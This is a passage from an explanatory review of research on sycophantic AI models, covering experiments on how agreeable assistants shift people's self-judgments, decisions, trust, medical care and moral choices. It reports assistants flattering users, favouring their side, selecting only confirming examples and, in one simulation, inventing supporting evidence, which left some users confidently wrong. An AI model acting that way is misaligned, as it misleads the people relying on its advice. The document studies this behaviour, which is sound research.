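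Agreement alone probably has a much smaller effect on people's sense of being in the right than the 0.64 from the live chat. A modest effect would still matter if it determined whether someone hesitating to apologize did so.

### Political opinions

Agreement may have a clearer effect on opinions about public issues than on judgments about who is to blame in a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) by Rathje and colleagues as evidence that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant can make people's political views more extreme. An assistant can easily give a partisan facts and arguments they haven't heard, but when it takes Ruth's side against her friend, it has only her account to work with and can add less.

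Rathje and colleagues were also concerned about overconfidence, including in people's opinions of themselves. In the three-week trial, however, people who used the sycophantic assistant did not come to rate themselves significantly more favourably, compared with the average person, than people who used the neutral one. The two findings could both be right, because Rathje and colleagues studied one conversation about politics, while the trial covered three weeks of conversations about personal problems.

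### Trust and the choice of adviser

People generally like assistants that agree with them. In the *Science* experiments, participants rated agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the live chat, they also trusted the agreeing assistant more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. As with the main results, some of the difference may come from participants disliking an assistant that called their behaviour unacceptable.

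Agreement doesn't always increase trust. In *Be friendly, not friends* (2026), Sun and Wang found that it increased trust in an assistant with a less friendly manner by making the assistant seem more authentic. When the assistant was already friendly, agreement made it seem less authentic and lowered trust. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern, in which agreement raised people's belief in an adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm. Too much warmth and agreement together can apparently seem insincere. But a warm tone didn't significantly change how far agreement shifted people's judgments, so an assistant that seems insincere may still influence them.

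When people can compare assistants, many prefer one that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without telling them which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to call its advice objective.

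An experiment from November 2026 suggests that people can also value disagreement if the adviser shares their reasons. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 British and American participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that seemed to fit the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

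For example, a parent who puts family first has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. An adviser could recommend turning down the promotion because parents care for their children by being present, or because doing so would leave the parent free for a bigger one later. The adviser could also recommend taking the promotion because the money would help the parent care for the family.

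Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons, and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. The gap between 40% and 31% was statistically significant, but the true gap could plausibly be as small as three percentage points.

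This preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting on their behalf. Two of the advisers shared the participant's reasons, but only one of them also shared the participant's decision. Among people who chose any adviser, the balance between these two shifted by 12.9 percentage points toward the one that shared the decision. People may welcome a different view when they can ignore it, but prefer an adviser that would decide as they would when it acts for them. However, the new tasks also differed in other ways. For example, participants couldn't see what the advisers would say.

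These results don't necessarily conflict with the popularity of the sycophantic assistant. Participants in the November experiment read about someone else's dilemma and saw the three replies side by side, and nobody criticised anything they had done themselves. The researchers also inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so the adviser meant to disagree may sometimes have recommended what the participant already wanted.

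Even so, the experiment suggests how an assistant could disagree with Ruth without driving her to another adviser. If she cares most about loyalty, it could tell her that loyalty is a reason to ask her friend what happened before accusing her. Ruth might accept that more readily than being told she was in the wrong, though the experiment measured only which adviser people would choose, not whether they would change their minds.

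## Whether an agreeable assistant changes what people choose

The experiments on interpersonal conflict measured how people judged themselves and what they intended to do, not what they chose. In the largest experiment on choices, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,510 American adults to make a series of decisions, some of them after discussing the decision with an assistant. An ordinary assistant favoured the user's side but still drew people away from their initial leanings, so people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to it than they did without a conversation. A more sycophantic assistant left the gap between them almost unchanged.

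### How the 30-task experiment worked

The researchers took all 30 tasks from an earlier study, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result. For example, participants had to split $1,000 between savings and shares, decide how much of $3 to give a stranger, or estimate a tax bill. In 24 of the tasks, the decision could have real consequences, usually for the participant's pay. Each participant did ten tasks in a random order.

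In each task, participants first read about the decision and said which of two options they were leaning towards, such as sending the stranger little or nothing, or sending a substantial amount. The researchers then randomly assigned them to have no conversation, talk to an ordinary assistant or talk to a more sycophantic one, before they made their final choice. Each participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks.

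The two assistants had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. Each began with a ready-made message that described the decision and which way the participant was leaning, and 86% of participants sent it unedited. A typical conversation lasted three minutes, with four or five messages from each side.

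Another AI model measured sycophancy by checking each conversation against a list of 201 considerations that might come up. Of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic assistant. The ordinary assistant was therefore sycophantic too, but more than a third of its points supported the other side.

### What happened to people's choices

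Without a conversation, the final choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each group moving roughly 0.11 toward the other. The more sycophantic assistant reduced it by only 0.033 (95% interval from a reduction of 0.10 to an increase of 0.04). Added sycophancy removed most of the narrowing, but on average it did not leave people further apart than having no conversation did.

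| Change compared with no conversation, in SD units | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gap between the choices of opposite-leaning groups | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between the groups' confidence in their own directions | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty of having chosen well, in other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

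The second row of the table shows a harm from sycophancy that does not appear in participants' choices. When participants said how sure they were that the right answer lay in a given direction, the more sycophantic assistant made the groups diverge. It also made people more certain than the ordinary assistant did that they had chosen well, at least where there was no right answer to check against. This fits the calorie experiment, in which agreement raised confidence more than it improved judgment.

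The ordinary assistant made people more accurate in the seven tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic one may have too, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, its effect falls to 0.04 and is no longer statistically significant.

The experiment had no even-handed assistant, but the results allow a rough guess at its effect. Raising the share of supporting considerations from 62% to 77% reduced convergence by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, lowering the share from 62% to 50% would have added about 0.14, for a total of roughly 0.36. An ordinary assistant's slant may therefore do some harm, even though talking to it is better than deciding alone.

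The figure of 0.22 partly reflects how the researchers measured choices. Three of the tasks had only two options, and in such tasks anything that makes people choose more randomly also makes the groups' choices more similar. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' certainty about which option was better, the convergence fell to 0.14 but remained statistically significant. The improvement in accuracy also suggests that the assistant was not simply confusing people.

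The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task, about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, had comparable evidence of divergence.

With ordinary instructions, both models narrowed the gap between choices. With more sycophantic instructions, GPT-4o still narrowed it by 0.09, while GPT-5.2 had no clear effect in either direction.

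### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most of them (84.7%) correctly predicted that the ordinary assistant would be sycophantic. When asked what would happen if it was, 82.3% expected it to push people who leaned in opposite directions further apart, and only 10% expected those people to converge as much as they did in the experiment.

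Most of the researchers who predicted convergence seem to have done so for the wrong reason. Almost three-quarters of them expected sycophancy to backfire, perhaps because they thought obvious flattery would make people reconsider. If they had been right, more sycophancy would have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Only 2.4% of all researchers predicted both that choices would converge and that sycophancy would reduce the convergence.

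The survey may have made the researchers look more mistaken than they were, because they answered questions about sycophancy just before making their forecast. Those questions probably made them think more about flattery than about the useful information an assistant might also provide.

### Whether the market will produce more sycophantic assistants

The result would be less reassuring if commercial assistants were more sycophantic than the ordinary one in the experiment. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading products of September 2026. All of them raised more considerations for the user's side than against it, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. Models have not become more one-sided since 2024. However,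 the comparison covered only first replies to questions about the experimental tasks. Anthropic found that Claude was much more sycophantic about relationships than about most other subjects, so the slant may be larger in conversations like Ruth's.

Participants did not want more sycophancy than the ordinary assistant gave them. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this was only marginally significant. The differences are tiny, but they give companies no reason to add flattery. In the comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of participants preferred a sycophantic assistant, but the alternatives were neutral and challenging assistants, so people may like some agreement without wanting more than ordinary assistants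 already give.

People might also harm themselves by asking for advice on the decisions where it distorts their judgment. To test this, the researchers asked participants before most decisions whether they would rather discuss that decision or a later one. The ordinary assistant brought choices together by 0.20 whether or not participants had wanted to discuss the decision. Participants were keener to discuss complex tasks and those with a right answer, and less keen to discuss moral ones.

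Frequent users were not more vulnerable either. The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.26 among people who used AI tools at least weekly and by 0.10 among everyone else.

### Correcting for an assistant's bias

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect an assistant to take their side and correct for it. In their mathematical model, two users have different initial opinions about the best action. The assistant has some imperfect evidence of its own about what is best, and its advice to each user equals that evidence plus a slant toward the user's leaning. Each user subtracts the slant they expect, then takes a weighted average of the result and their initial opinion. The change in the gap between the two users is then:

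change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

Here w is the weight each user gives to the corrected advice. It is higher when users are less sure of their own opinions, when the assistant's evidence is more precise, and when its slant is more predictable. If the assistant's slant is exactly what users expect, the slant drops out of the formula and advice always narrows the gap.

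For example, suppose Ruth rates the case for confronting her friend at 70 out of 100, and Daniel, who has a similar problem, rates his at 30. The assistant's evidence supports a rating of 50 for both, but it shifts its advice 10 points toward each person's view, to 60 for Ruth and 40 for Daniel. Both expect this slant and correct the advice back to 50. If they then give the corrected advice and their own rating equal weight, Ruth ends at 60 and Daniel at 40, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20.

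Now suppose the slant is 30 but they still expect 10. The advice is 80 for Ruth and 20 for Daniel, which they correct to 70 and 30. These are the opinions they started with, so neither changes their opinion. That is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic assistant. With a slant of 40, the corrected advice would be 80 and 20, and they would end at 75 and 25, further apart than they began.

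If Ruth and Daniel had never used an assistant and expected no slant, even the ordinary slant of 10 would affect them. They would take 60 and 40 at face value and end at 65 and 35, so the gap between them would still narrow, but by 10 points instead of 20.

In this model, choices diverge only if the unexpected part of the slant is larger than half the initial gap. The experiment's initial gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so an assistant's slant would have to exceed what people expected by more than about 0.51. If participants fully expected the ordinary assistant's slant, the results imply that they gave its advice a weight of about 0.21 and that the more sycophantic assistant's slant exceeded what they expected by about 0.44, which is fairly close to the level at which choices would diverge.

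The experiment did not measure what participants expected, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The larger convergence among frequent users is consistent with it, since they have had more chance to learn how assistants behave. But they also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention. The model also predicts that frequent users should have converged more than infrequent users with the more sycophantic assistant, because they would have subtracted more of its slant, but both groups converged by about 0.03. Both comparisons are imprecise, but the second counts somewhat against the model.

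Some users expect chatbots to agree with them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users explained that during training, human raters reward replies that affirm their views. Some LGBTQ+ people interviewed for *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) called chatbots "pandering" and "too pro-me". Others valued the validation, often because they had no comparable support from people.

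People who know that an assistant tends to agree may still not know how much to discount its advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the agreeing and disapproving assistants as equally objective, which suggests they didn't notice the slant. People may correct for it unconsciously, but neither study tested this.

### When the assistant chooses the evidence

An assistant can also mislead people by choosing which evidence to show them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who suggests a hypothesis to an assistant, which then produces an example that would be likely if the hypothesis were true. The user updates their beliefs correctly but treats the example as independent evidence, because they don't know the assistant based it on their suggestion.

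Suppose the user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability of p(h | d₀). The user suggests one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, and the assistant replies with new data, d₁. Over many such users, the probability of receiving a particular d₁ is

P(d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀), summed over all hypotheses.

This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. When one averages the users' new beliefs over everything the assistant might say, the two cancel:

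average new belief in h = Σ P(d₁) × [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / P(d₁)] = p(h | d₀), summed over all possible data.

On average, users learn nothing. If the data came from the real world instead, their beliefs would move toward the truth as they saw more of it.

Individual users do change their minds, however. In another invented example, many people in Ruth's position think there is a 60% chance that their friend was careless and a 40% chance that the friend was malicious. Sixty percent of them suggest carelessness to the assistant, and the rest suggest malice. The assistant replies with a point that favours one explanation, and the point matches the user's suggestion 80% of the time. Users assume that the point matches the truth 80% of the time.

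A user who hears a point in favour of carelessness then raises the probability of carelessness to 86%, while one who hears a point in favour of malice lowers it to 27%. The average across all users is still 60%, but it is now 74% among those who suggested carelessness and 39% among those who suggested malice, although they all began with the same belief. Their beliefs diverge because they do not expect the slant and the assistant has no evidence of its own to offer.

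Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, participants stated their current guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received a new set of numbers from GPT-5.1.

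The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the assistant. One gave examples that fitted the participant's guess, and another gave examples that contradicted it. A third took even numbers from a random list, regardless of the guess. The fourth had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and the fifth had no special instructions about how to choose examples.

| Assistant in Batista and Griffiths | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
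|---|---:|---:|
| Random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 with no special instructions had about the same effect as the assistant designed to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and few found the rule. Participants who got random examples instead found it five times as often.

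The rule was found by 11.8% of participants whose assistant had to praise them, no worse than with the ordinary assistant, so the harm seems to have come from the choice of examples rather than from flattery. This agrees with the 30-task experiment, in which the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

The puzzle experiment shows that an ordinary assistant can make people more confident in a wrong answer, but it overstates the risk in most conversations. The assistant was participants' only source of evidence, and they had no reason to expect it to choose examples that fit their guesses. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether talking to one was worse than thinking alone. Participants who got random examples were the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating, so their large drop in confidence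 is less certain.

Even users who know about the slant may be unable to correct for it if the assistant selects the facts. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who began undecided between a true and a false belief. In each round, the user stated an opinion and the chatbot reported one piece of evidence. When it was being sycophantic, the chatbot reported whatever evidence would best support that opinion, even if that evidence was made up.

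The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was more common when even one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made it rarer but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced it but did not eliminate it.

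This need not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann. In their model, the assistant adds a roughly known amount to its advice, which users can subtract, but a user who hears one true fact cannot recover the others that the chatbot left out. The two analyses also concern different outcomes, and people's choices could converge on average while a few people become badly mistaken. The real conversations lasted only three minutes, so they provide little evidence about what happens after 100 rounds.

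### An experiment on donations

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether advice changed how people split money between themselves and a charity. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice.

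ChatGPT affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. It never openly challenged anyone, and the humans did so in only 3% of conversations. Comparing ChatGPT with these advisers is fairer than comparing it with Reddit users, because the advisers were talking live to the person they were advising. The results suggest that assistants are more agreeable than people, although strangers also rarely challenge each other in ordinary conversation.

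Participants rated the AI's advice much higher than the humans' for quality and for how convincing it was, with standardised effects of about 0.9 on both. ChatGPT also wrote about eight times as many words, and was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations.

None of this had a detectable effect on how much people donated. Average donations were £25.8 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. People's confidence in their decisions didn't differ significantly either.

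However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With 144 people in the ChatGPT group, 129 in the group without advice, and a standard deviation of about £24 in individual donations, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about £8 (0.34 standard deviations). The 95% interval for ChatGPT's effect runs from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. That range includes a £5 reduction, which would be a sixth of the average donation, so the result does not show that the advice was harmless to the charity.

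The averages also cannot show whether people with opposite leanings moved further apart or closer together. If ChatGPT encouraged generous people to give £10 more and selfish people to give £10 less, the average might not change. It might also stay the same if ChatGPT moved both groups toward the middle.

The effect may have been small partly because ChatGPT adapted its advice to what users already wanted to do, which gave them less reason to change their choice. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisers suggested. Participants' initial preferences also strongly predicted their final donations.

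### How this fits with the research on conflicts

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people felt more in the right when the assistant agreed with them than when it disapproved. The 30-task experiment instead compared a more sycophantic assistant with an ordinary one, and this difference could explain most of the apparent conflict between the results. The share of supporting considerations was 15 percentage points higher with the more sycophantic assistant, which moved people's choices about 0.09 standard deviations toward their own leaning. If the effect grew in proportion, raising that share from 0 to 100% would move choices about 0.6 standard deviations, close to the 0.64 that separated agreement from disapproval in conversations about real conflicts.

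The match may be partly a coincidence, because the calculation goes far beyond the range that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, and a choice about money is different from a rating of one's own conduct. But the calculation shows that the results are compatible. People who talk to an assistant that always agrees can end up far apart from people who talk to one that always disagrees, even though an ordinary assistant, which does some of both, leaves people less extreme than they would be without advice.

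The pattern is similar in research on politics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not affect political attitudes in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, but models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

The assistant also had more to teach people in the 30 tasks than it would in a quarrel. Someone estimating a tax bill may not know how tax brackets work, and even a sycophantic assistant can explain them. When Ruth asks about her friend, the assistant has only her account to go on. In terms of the model, the assistant's evidence is mostly her own opinion, so even if she corrected perfectly for its slant, she would learn little that could improve her answer.

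The outcomes also differ. Ruth may feel more in the right after talking to an agreeable assistant and still make the same choice. Similarly, the more sycophantic assistant made people surer of their leanings but didn't make their choices diverge.

None of the 30 tasks involved a quarrel or anyone the participant knew. The closest were the moral tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, and the evidence for convergence was weaker there. In these tasks, the ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.07, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07. The effect did not differ significantly from that in the other tasks, but the interval includes zero, so an ordinary assistant might not bring people like Ruth and Daniel closer together at all.

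## Which areas of life give machine advice the most influence

The 30-task experiment found no significant difference between kinds of task in how much an assistant influenced people's choices. Older research gives reasons to expect a difference, since people may trust machines less with questions that seem to call for intuition and may think a machine will overlook what is special about their own case. There is good evidence for both ideas, but most of it concerns which adviser people would pick. It is much less clear whether advice about friendship or morality has less effect than advice about money or health once someone has read it.

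### Questions that seem to call for intuition

People tend to think that machines can match humans at logic but not at emotion or intuition. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments, with over 56,000 participants, on how this belief affects the use of algorithms. In one, the researchers ran four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating, the click rate was 2.1% for the human adviser and 0.5% for the algorithm. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

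People clicked before they had read any advice, so a click shows only interest in an adviser. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees an ad, so the four audiences may have differed. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), more people clicked on the algorithm's dating ad when the ad claimed that studies favoured using objective data to choose a partner. This suggests that the reluctance comes partly from how people think about dating, not only algorithms.

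Dating and finance differ in many ways, so another experiment kept the task the same and changed only its description. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. Among participants who had read that algorithms could create art and music and understand emotions, the gap disappeared, with averages of 0.36 and 0.40.

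In 2019, researchers had to tell people that machines could do things like write a poem or talk with someone about a bad day. People who have used a current assistant for either already know this. If people discounted machine advice on subjective questions because they doubted machines had these abilities, they should now discount it less.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions and found no evidence that they rated an answer lower because it came from an algorithm. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and other choices and could often tell whether a person or a language model had written them, though they were right less than 75% of the time. Overall, they were no more likely to agree with one source than the other.

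How subjective a task is also doesn't explain all the differences between areas of life. *Not all AI is created equal* found especially negative reactions to AI in transport and public safety, and milder ones in business and management. Driving is a more objective task than managing people, so something else, perhaps physical danger, must explain this difference.

### The belief that one's own case is different

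Patients may resist a medical machine because they think it will treat them as an average case. A woman who reacts badly to most painkillers, for example, may expect a doctor to take this into account and a machine to miss it. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) restate the results of their ten earlier experiments on this idea, which they call "uniqueness neglect". Participants were less likely to use care from a machine than the same care from a person, and would pay more to switch from a machine to a person than the other way round.

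In one experiment, people chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type, accuracy (81, 84 or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). The analysis gave each attribute a score for its influence on the choice. Being a machine counted against a provider (−29.8) slightly more than accuracy counted in its favour (26.5), and price mattered far less (−2.2). But people varied widely. The scores for being a machine had a standard deviation of 52, so if they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the machine at equal accuracy and price. The experiment's description of the machine as "robotic" probably made it less appealing.

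Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, objected that Longoni and colleagues' own research showed people choosing machines that performed better. In three of the experiments, participants compared a person with a machine for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or heart surgery, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the machine. Average scores were between 4.6 and 5.3 when the machine was slightly better, and between 5.5 and 6.0 when it was much better. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always reject machines, only that a performance advantage helps a machine less than the same advantage helps a human. The two sides mostly agree about the data, which show that people are initially reluctant to choose a medical machine but will do so if it performs well enough.

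The reluctance disappeared when the machine tailored its care to the individual, when a human oversaw its decisions, or when people were judging care for somebody else, whose case presumably seemed less special to them. An assistant that asks about symptoms and refers back to the answers should therefore meet little of this reluctance.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that people preferred AI to humans only for impersonal decisions at which AI seemed more capable, and that this preference was modest (0.27). MIT Sloan's examples are predicting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting. Coders, not participants, rated how much each context needed personalisation, so the analysis shows that preferences differ between kinds of decision, but not that people's beliefs about their own uniqueness cause the difference.

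### Health

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 2,280 people across two experiments read identical medical advice attributed to a physician, an AI or both. They were still less willing to follow it if they thought an AI was involved, even alongside a physician. This conflicts with the earlier finding that human oversight removes the reluctance. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* supports the earlier finding, since American adults were more likely to choose medical AI in scenarios where a clinician was present. They were also more likely to choose it when it performed better.

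When people don't know the source of medical advice, they are at least as willing to follow a machine's as a doctor's, even if the machine's is inaccurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 patients' questions that doctors had answered on a telemedicine site. Based on accuracy ratings from four physicians, the researchers classed 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each paired with a doctor's answer, an accurate AI answer or an inaccurate one. They imagined being the patient and rated how likely they were to follow the advice, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers.

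These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer bad AI advice to a doctor's, only that they had trouble recognising it. But "low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Some of the doctors' replies were also terse and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. In person, a patient can ask the doctor what a sentence means, which might close the gap.

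In a further experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI's help. The label had little effect on most ratings, but people rated accurate AI answers as more trustworthy when they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not significantly raise the trustworthiness ratings of inaccurate AI answers.

*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people found nurses more credible than AI, but how intuitive the advice seemed often mattered more than which of them gave it. If people accept whatever fits their existing ideas about health, an assistant that repeats those ideas will persuade them even if they don't trust machines.

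The influence of medical advice also depends on whether it is reassuring or alarming. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they needed no medical care than one that told them something was wrong. This seems to conflict with the eHealth survey, in which more people said AI advice had led them to skip care than to seek it. But the survey didn't measure how often the AI gave each kind of advice. Reassurance could prevent more visits than warnings cause, even if people are more sceptical of it, because most symptoms are minor and assistants give reassurance more often.

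The strongest evidence on health comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China, because it includes what happened to patients as well as what they intended to do. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered a medical chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with 117 of the hospital's doctors, typically a day before the appointment. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits. Patients with access to the chatbot used it before only 17% of their visits.

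When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, but it attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself. Medication, for example, came up in 59% of its replies but in only 11% of patients' messages.

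Care at the appointments shifted the same way. Offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the offer affected only the patients who took it up, the effects on them were about six times larger, a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests. Those are large effects for conversations in which patients typically sent one message. The assumption behind them may not quite hold, because the hospital's message encouraging patients to use the chatbot could have prompted some to prepare for the visit in other ways.

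Patients in this trial could not write their own prescriptions, so what they had read from the chatbot could change the outcome only if their doctor responded to it. The effects were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority.

Patients with access to the chatbot also said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice. Their doctors noticed lower compliance too, although they found these patients easier to talk to. The patients' answers are weak evidence, because only 13% responded to the survey and the response rate was lower in the chatbot group. Hospital records show no material change in whether patients bought their medicines or had their tests, so the chatbot may have made patients defer less to their doctors without changing whether they followed the advice.

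### Moral choices

A chatbot can have a good deal of influence on whether people think it right to sacrifice one life to save five, which would be unexpected if people distrusted machines on subjective questions. Krügel and colleagues demonstrated this influence in 2023. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it when the researchers reworded the question. They then gave each of 1,851 people one of six such answers, three for and three against, and asked for their own judgment. Some participants knew the answer came from a chatbot, while others thought it came from a "moral advisor".

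*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) summarises a study in which most people who read advice to sacrifice one person agreed with it, and only a minority of those who read the opposite advice disagreed with it. Participants tended to side with whichever answer they saw. Since each person saw only one answer, nobody could notice that the adviser was inconsistent. Anyone who asks an AI for personal advice would have the same difficulty unless they asked the question twice in different words.

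The reasons given for advice do not seem to be why people followed it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that participants followed advice as readily without reasons as with them, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. *Justification optional*, another version of the paper, reports 1,269 participants. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. That would also explain why the source made so little difference, since a person who mainly wants to stop deliberating can use anyone's answer.

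People seem to notice obvious faults in the reasons an assistant gives. A language model's moral recommendation is no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, but it may be less persuasive with patently absurd ones. This protects people from an assistant that gives absurd reasons, but not from one that gives plausible reasons for bad advice, which is the more likely problem with current models.

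In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would reverse a decision they had already made, which is different from agreeing with advice after reading it. The 130 participants, all in Japan, were aged either 19 to 28 or 65 to 83. They judged two versions of the trolley dilemma, in which saving five people meant either diverting a runaway trolley towards one person or pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. They then read an argument from ChatGPT against their decision. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgment about diverting the trolley, and 37% reversed their judgment about pushing the man.

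Those figures somewhat overstate the effect of the argument. People answered on a six-point scale, so a move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal. Some people would have changed their answer just from being asked again, and the before-and-after comparison cannot show how many. Still, neither general trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who reversed, which is hard to explain if distrust of machines is what limits their influence on moral questions.

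AI advice can affect moral behavior as well as opinions. Leib and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. The same research found that people followed AI advice on ethical decisions about as much as human advice.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people generally don't want machines to make moral decisions. But in the paper's own five studies, people rated AI more favourably than humans at upholding moral rules that someone else had set, because they thought it had no ulterior motives. If Ruth knows that her sister has never liked the friend, she might discount her sister's opinion, but she has no such reason to discount the assistant's, even if all it has done is take her side.

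### Money

Machines are supposed to have an advantage in financial advice, and people readily follow it. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, about 64% of people switched to the AI's recommendation when it differed from their first choice. That is nearly twice the rate at which ChatGPT's counterarguments reversed moral judgments.

However, the difference may have little to do with money. The AI in the finance experiment was always right, and many of the first choices it contradicted were plainly worse, so participants could often see why they should switch. Neither answer to the trolley problem is plainly worse. A fairer comparison would use financial decisions that also depend on the person's values, such as whether to lend a brother £5,000.

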